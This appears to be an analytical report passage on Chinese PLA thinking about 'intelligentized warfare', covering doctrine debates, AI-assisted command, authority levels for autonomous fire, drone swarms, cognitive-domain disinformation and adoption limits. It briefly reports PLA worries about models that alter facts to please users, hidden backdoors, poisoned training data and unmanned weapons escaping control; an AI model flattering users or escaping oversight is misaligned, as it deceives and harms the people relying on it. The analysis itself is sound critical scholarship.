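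Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the Army Infantry College, wrote in PLA Daily in March 2018 that intelligentized warfare had once been a subcategory of informatized warfare, along with digital and networked warfare. They called it "the highest form of informatized warfare". Digital warfare had concentrated on individual circuits and networked warfare on whole networks, whereas intelligentized warfare would combine human and machine intelligence, which agrees with the three stages that You Ji and Wang Kebin described. Wu Minwen expressed the same view in the title of a 2019 article, "Intelligentization Is the Advanced Stage of Informatization". A 2020 PLA Daily essay on operational thinking also kept AI inside the older framework. According to the essay, armies in the mechanized era had fought for control of the sea, air and land, and in the era of informatized war they would fight for control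 of information, cognition and intelligence.

However, Ren and Jing added that intelligentized warfare had "sublated" informatized warfare. Hegel and Marx used the term for overcoming something while preserving part of it, so a reader who sees a break between the two kinds of warfare could also accept that sentence.

Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, wrote in China Youth Daily in April 2019 that intelligentized warfare is inevitably informatized warfare at a higher level, because AI is a kind of information technology. But he also wrote that AI could change war as much as mechanization or nuclear weapons did, depending on how far it advances. Iida considers this combination of views the largest area of agreement in the debate. It is also the most defensible position, because it leaves open how large the change will be, but for the same reason it gives planners no basis for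 deciding when to reorganize.

### Forecasts and wars

Before the 2004 guideline, the PLA could study the wars in Kosovo and Iraq, but it had no comparable war to study when the concept of intelligentized warfare took shape. Kania observed in 2017 that PLA thinking about AI owed more to the game of Go than to war. Go is a poor model for war because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and AlphaGo could practise by playing itself millions of times. Commanders have to act on incomplete information against an enemy who tries to deceive them, and they have very few wars to learn from.

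The foreign programmes are better evidence, but only of what other governments intended. American planners expected AI to matter, and the PLA took that expectation seriously. Each side could then cite the other's plans as a reason for its own, though neither had seen an intelligentized war.

Some writers used past wars to forecast future ones. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) compared the length of the "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in five conflicts. It took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that both found and struck their targets made it almost instantaneous. The contributor concluded that war was entering an era of kills within seconds and that human experience alone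 would be too slow to keep up.

Better sensors and communications produced most of this large fall before 2003. The last figure is for a drone that carries its own camera and missile, generally with a person controlling it remotely. The series therefore shows that informatization worked. It supports the case for AI only indirectly, by suggesting that people will become the slowest part of the cycle once everything else is fast.

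By late 2020, PLA writers could point to real fighting. Wu Zhizhong called Nagorno-Karabakh a textbook example of drone warfare and a possible sign of the coming era. PLA Daily described Syria, where pickup trucks and stealth aircraft fought in the same war, as a mixture of mechanized, informatized and "primary" intelligentized warfare. These modest claims came after Xi had called for integrated development in July 2020, two months before the Nagorno-Karabakh war began.

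The concept of intelligentized warfare rests on weaker evidence than the 2004 guideline did, though the forecast could still be right. Waiting for a war to confirm it also carries risk, as the PLA learned in 1991 when it found itself unprepared for high-technology war. Fravel's theory, which ties major changes in military strategy to recent wars, would not have predicted a new guideline in 2019.

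### The guideline since 2019

In August 2019 Yatsuzuka noted that the government's white paper had renamed the guideline and mentioned intelligentized warfare, and he inferred that the new strategy "seems to be" designed with such warfare in mind. Wuthnow and Fravel's comparison of terminology counts against this. They checked six components, where Fravel had earlier used four, and called the new strategy largely a relabelling. It may be the only guideline like this, because all nine earlier ones had at least minor changes of substance. Yatsuzuka's inference was reasonable when he made it, but theirs rests on more evidence.

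The strongest evidence against them comes from the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which the National Defense University produced rather than the AMS. Its postscript describes the form of war as shifting from informatization to intelligentization, and a chapter on operations calls the basic form of operations "multi-domain integrated joint operations", adding "multi-domain" to the old term. Yet the chapter on war planning still refers to "informationized local wars", whose intelligentized features were "becoming steadily more apparent". Wuthnow, who compared the book with its 2017 edition in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021), did not consider it a fundamental rethinking.

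In his most recent statement, on 30 July 2026, Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should make more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies, develop its network information system, and "gradually establish an intelligent military system", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese report has 智能化军事体系, so "intelligent" here translates the same word as the theorists' "intelligentized". The defence ministry's spokesperson had already used the phrase in November 2020, calling the building of such a system a major trend in world military development. Xi now set it as a task for the PLA, and "gradually" suggests it will take a long time. Like the formula of 2020, the task concerns how to build the force, and Xi did not announce a new basis of preparations.

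PLA Daily's contributors are bolder. Chai Shan wrote there in September 2025 that the future form of air warfare is "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized". The Washington Times (2026) presented the article as an internal military report, although it had appeared in the PLA's own newspaper. It also quoted an American air force think tank that saw in the article "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The article is a signed piece, which makes it weaker evidence of policy than either description suggests.

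On 12 November 2026, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng published a more careful account in PLA Daily. They attribute intelligentization to advances in technology, competition between major powers, and the inability of human staffs to process the data that informatized forces collect. They write that AI already approaches or exceeds human performance in recognizing images, planning routes and generating plans. They expect military systems to change in three stages. First, AI improves separate parts of a system without changing its structure. Once the use of AI passes a critical point, command, organization and the grouping of forces have to change to accommodate it. Finally, the system learns and adapts by itself, under rules and supervision that people set.

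This sequence partly reconciles the two sides of the earlier dispute, because it has continuity in the first stage and a break in the second. But Sheng and his co-authors do not say where the critical point lies or how the PLA would recognize it.

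## What intelligentized warfare asks of AI, and how far practice has followed

PLA writers disagree about whether intelligentized warfare breaks with informatized warfare, but they describe it in similar ways. They expect AI to help make command decisions, cheap unmanned systems to do most of the fighting at the front, and the struggle for information to grow into a struggle over what people believe and decide. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare.

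Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's ground forces, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023. Takagi (2025) reports in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, published in the American journal Joint Force Quarterly, that more than a third of them, 132, discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. The four main uses were military decision-making (40 articles), unmanned weapons (27), operations in the cognitive domain (14) and awareness of the battlefield situation (10).

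### Command systems as partners

In an informatized force, the command system gathers, processes and transmits information, and the commander decides. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors called such systems "external tools of the human brain" in PLA Daily in January 2020. They expected AI to make the system an extension of the commander's brain, so that people and machines would decide together. Iida also reports that Dong Jianmin, writing in China National Defense Daily, gave the usual reason for wanting this, which is that a commander who decides alone will decide too late.

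Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng described a recent version of the partnership between people and machines in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026, leaving questions of aims and values to people and calculation to machines. They argue that the best plan may stop being the best while the staff is still looking for it, so commanders should settle for a good plan in time, and AI should give them the odds of each enemy move instead of a single prediction. Front-line soldiers, drones and sensors would assess the situation independently and share their conclusions, so the force could keep working after losing a headquarters.

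Not all PLA writers accept that AI should become a partner rather than a tool. A PLA Daily article on 31 December 2024 insisted that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", as quoted in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

### How much authority to give AI

Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun, of the AMS, proposed a division of authority in PLA Daily on 18 April 2019. The table shows their scheme as Iida describes it. A campaign is a large operation made up of many battles, and a theatre command would normally run it.

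| Level | Decisions | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Choosing targets, giving permission to fire | AI commands in air, missile and network defence. Humans take direct command if the case is politically sensitive, has a special objective or arises in a complex environment |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets, allocating resources | AI receives part of the authority |
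| Strategic | Command of personnel, when to start and end combat, weapons that can cause mass casualties | AI assists, and humans keep the final decision however far AI advances |

Yuan and co-authors justified the tactical rule on the grounds that a defence that waits for a person may react too slowly and fail. At the campaign level, they expected AI to save time and resources.

Air defence in a war over Taiwan shows how the scheme might work. Suppose the PLA is loading an invasion fleet in the ports of Fujian, and Taiwan attacks the ports with cruise missiles and drones. The leadership in Beijing decides when to start and end the war, and AI can help only by estimating how Taiwan or the United States might respond. At the campaign level, the Eastern Theater Command has more ports, airfields and command posts than missile batteries to protect them. AI predicts where the next attacks will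 come and drafts a plan for moving the batteries and rationing their interceptors. Officers approve the plan, though they might let the system make small transfers by itself. At the tactical level, sixty objects approach one port within two minutes. The system separates missiles from decoys, assigns interceptors and fires without human approval.

If one of the sixty might be an American patrol aircraft, the decision to fire is politically sensitive and a human has to make it. But either the AI or an officer must first notice that the case is an exception. If the AI does this, the safeguard depends on the same identification that may be wrong. If an officer checks every object, the defence loses the speed that justified automatic fire. The PLA could reduce the problem by forbidding automatic fire in certain areas or at certain kinds of aircraft, though this would let some attackers through.

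The example also shows that the levels are hard to separate. Shooting down the American aircraft could bring the United States into the war, and Yuan's group reserves decisions of that size for the leadership. Similarly, a system that wastes its interceptors on decoys during the first night spoils the campaign plan, even though it has no authority over that plan.

In January 2019, Li Minghai had gone much further, describing not only ordinary cooperation between people and machines but also a "cloud brain" that would connect scattered units, pool their information and repair itself after a cyberattack. Li suggested that, with further progress, neural networks might become more self-aware and make even strategic decisions without human involvement. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?* observed that Li offered no concrete steps for achieving this. The idea persisted in some of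 the 2023 articles in Takagi's sample, which envisage AI first finding historical parallels for commanders, then drafting whole operational plans, and finally dominating decisions from planning through to combat.

On 30 April 2019, twelve days after the AMS scheme appeared, Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces wrote that humans would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". Wang argued that AI is a product of human wisdom and cannot surpass human creativity or flexibility. This argument is weak because humans also created AlphaGo, which beat the best human players.

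PLA Daily has since printed a better argument: only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This concerns who should answer for a decision, so progress in AI does not refute it. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles by keyword. Articles stating that human commanders have final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the claim also became more common relative to coverage of AI. Lim treats this as evidence of the PLA's public commitment, not of what officers privately believe.

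### Swarms in place of precision weapons

The precision weapons on which the 2004 guideline relied are expensive. In a July 2019 PLA Daily article that Iida summarizes, Chai Shan argued that swarms, groups of unmanned craft that coordinate through shared algorithms, could overcome this limit. According to Chai, a swarm costs less than the air-to-ground missiles it would replace and can finish its task after losing some of its craft. It also spreads out, which makes it harder to destroy and helps it get through defences.

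Lan Shunzheng, a researcher at the Yuanwang think tank, also considered the defender's costs. If an interceptor costs ten times as much as the drone it destroys, a defender who hits every drone still spends far more than the attacker. Li Fenglei, of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, expected soldiers to withdraw to the rear, where they would decide strategy and direct campaigns while machines carried out tactics.

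The comparison with missiles somewhat overstates the drones' value. Drones cheap enough to lose by the hundred usually carry less explosive and have a shorter range than missiles, and even at its narrowest the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide. Defenders can also use guns, jamming and cheap drones of their own against them.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA links. Wang and colleagues infer that the PLA expects swarms to fight other swarms, based on the range of missions its engineers were studying. Much of the research deals with basic problems such as avoiding collisions, dividing up targets and keeping drones in contact under interference. In January 2026, Chinese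 state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had tested their algorithms on real aircraft, and that one operator could control more than 200 drones. Wang and colleagues still class swarms as a technology under development.

### The cognitive domain

Attacks on information systems deny the enemy information, while attacks in the cognitive domain aim to make the enemy misjudge what it sees, or lose the will to fight even if it judges correctly. Li Yi wrote in People's Daily in January 2020 that the aim is to remove an enemy's ability to resist by weakening its commanders' judgement and resolve. The PLA writers Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning expected the contest in the cognitive domain to replace the traditional emphasis on controlling land, sea and air.

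Civilians are also targets. Several of the articles Takagi read compare information to ammunition, which works best when it suits the target. The attacker would study a population's browsing and shopping records, as advertisers do, and tailor false stories or fabricated videos to it. Recommendation algorithms would then deliver this material to people's devices. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could analyse opinion and write the disinformation.

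Propaganda and deception long predate AI, which mainly makes them cheaper and easier to tailor to individuals. They might not work, and the PLA could not be sure they had weakened Taiwan's will to resist until the fighting began, whereas an advertiser can check sales figures the next day. Dong Jianmin's more ambitious goal of controlling the enemy's thoughts and consciousness goes well beyond what targeted messages could plausibly achieve.

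### What PLA writers worry about

Many PLA authors see serious problems with military AI. Machine learning requires large amounts of labelled data, or examples that someone has correctly identified. Reconnaissance mostly yields unlabelled data, and an enemy will mix in false signals or try to contaminate the training set. Takagi found articles warning that biased data could make weapons malfunction, and that unmanned weapons could escape control and kill civilians indiscriminately. Other authors feared that military operations would move faster than political leaders could decide, causing a first strike or an unintended escalation.

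Some of these writers support the programme anyway because they think AI will change war enough to make today's problems irrelevant. One cites early twentieth-century London, where the manure of 300,000 horses seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced the horses. Takagi counters with the theorists of the 1920s who wrongly believed that bombing alone could win wars. Neither example proves much, because each writer chose it knowing how it had turned out. Takagi's narrower conclusion, that the PLA knows it may be overestimating AI, is well supported.

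Complaints from 2023 that ChatGPT could not be updated in real time applied to that year's chatbots. The worries about deception should last longer, because an enemy can adapt to a better model. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that PLA Daily warned in June 2026 of models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. A PLA Daily article of 5 November 2026 concedes that AI makes the battlefield more transparent, but says uncertainty remains in every link of the chain of command, in a form that is harder to see.

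The doubts vary with the kind of publication. Wang and colleagues found that PLA journals discuss scarce data, invented answers, hidden backdoors and officers who do not understand AI, but pay little attention to uncontrolled AI or escalation. Takagi had found both of those concerns in PLA Daily. The difference is probably because the journals mostly publish engineers, who write about faults they can hope to fix, while the newspaper's theory pages cover wider questions. If so, the people building the systems may not be the ones thinking about how a war could escalate.

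Senior authors continue to ask more of AI. Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, summarized two articles that appeared in China Military Science in August 2026. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, called for algorithms that produce optimal plans and AI that automates decisions in real time. Zhu also put cognitive warfare at the core of advanced combat capability. In the other, scholars from the same university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint decision-making by humans and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans. Zhu's call for optimal plans conflicts with the advice of Zhang and Meng, who told commanders in November to stop looking for them.

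### What the PLA has adopted

The PLA's use of AI is easiest to confirm in supply management. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many more reports of its use in education and simulated training. They found "only conceptual discussions" of faster combat decisions and cooperation among several AI systems, and no sign of concrete applications. Secrecy could explain part of the difference, since a government has less reason to hide a smart warehouse than a targeting system.

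Other evidence is visible but hard to interpret. In April 2024 the CMC dissolved the Strategic Support Force and set up an Information Support Force to run the PLA's networks, and in June 2025 the new force received its own university. Unmanned units took part in the Beijing parade of September 2025, which showed that the equipment exists but revealed little about how well it works against an enemy. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA has turned lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into training, procurement and changes in force structure. This suggests that the PLA is learning about drones faster than it is automating command, although most drones in Ukraine still have human operators and do not coordinate with one another.

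Access to chips is uncertain. At least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced processors from the American company Nvidia, according to Internetua. Two of the universities, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group closely tied to the arms industry. The attempts suggest that Chinese alternatives did not meet all of the laboratories' needs, but they don't show how many chips the laboratories received or whether a shortage delayed any weapon.

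Data may be the harder constraint. China has not fought a major war since its conflict with Vietnam in 1979, so its AI must learn largely from exercises and simulations. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of the PLA's weaknesses published in November 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists falsified training certificates, evaluations and maintenance records among the effects of corruption. Ma (2026), in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, reports from the same study that exercises are often scripted or too easy, and Chinese critics describe some pilot training as "nanny-style". A model trained on such records would learn an inaccurate picture of how the PLA performs.

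### Whether the joint force exists

The plans for AI at the campaign level assume that the services already share sensors, data and commanders, as the CMC has wanted since it adopted integrated joint operations in 2004. The theatre commands now provide the organization for this. Jones and colleagues expect these standing joint commands to improve matters but still think the PLA would struggle with joint operations in a major war. They also doubt that it could quickly find and hit targets it had not planned for, a capability that integrated joint operations were supposed to make routine. According to Ma, the observers they interviewed judged the air force far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones.

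The CSIS study was designed to look for weaknesses, and many of its interviewees serve in armed forces that might have to fight China. But the PLA's own newspaper also gives evidence of weakness. PLA Daily reported on 30 January 2026 that the Southern Theater Command, the PLA's current model for joint training, had only begun to explore common requirements, training plans and standards of evaluation. The U.S. Army War College's *The PLA's Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase* states its conclusion in its title. By May, the command had new measures for assessing joint training, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #22* (2026).

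The PLA's exercises have become more ambitious. The Diplomat's *From Four Sea Coordination to Five Sea Integration* (2025) describes a shift since 2022 from single-service drills to large exercises in which several services and theatre commands rehearse a campaign against Taiwan. The PLA held another in late December 2025, which Tang (2026), in *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, considers an advance in rehearsing an invasion. However, Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, concluded that the surge of Chinese forces into the Western Pacific in October and November 2026 was not a single coordinated exercise, but probably several overlapping operations.

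Xi's purges have removed some of the people responsible for making a joint force work. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a CMC vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Liu's department connects the CMC with the theatre commands, and Jamestown Foundation's *After the Purge* argues that the removal further weakened joint capability. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argues that the purge will probably hinder large joint operations but hardly affect front-line units' ability to fight.

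Lim links the purges to the enthusiasm for AI, suggesting that Xi hopes machines will compensate for commanders he does not trust. The PLA has long complained of officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions independently, so AI advice could well appeal to it. But Zhang and Meng want frontline units to think for themselves, and according to Ma's account of the CSIS study, the purges have left weaker commanders who show less initiative and depend more on central decisions. The PLA also divides command between a military officer and a political commissar, which could slow decisions that AI is supposed to speed up.

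None of this makes the PLA weak. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, points to ferries modified to launch amphibious vehicles, dozens of hardened air bases and a rapidly growing missile force. Most of these would be dangerous without any AI. Some AI could also be useful before the services learn to fight together, because a single air-defence unit can automate its fire using its own radar. Moving interceptors among the army, navy and air force during a campaign requires shared data and a commander whom all three obey, and the PLA is still writing the training standards for such joint operations.
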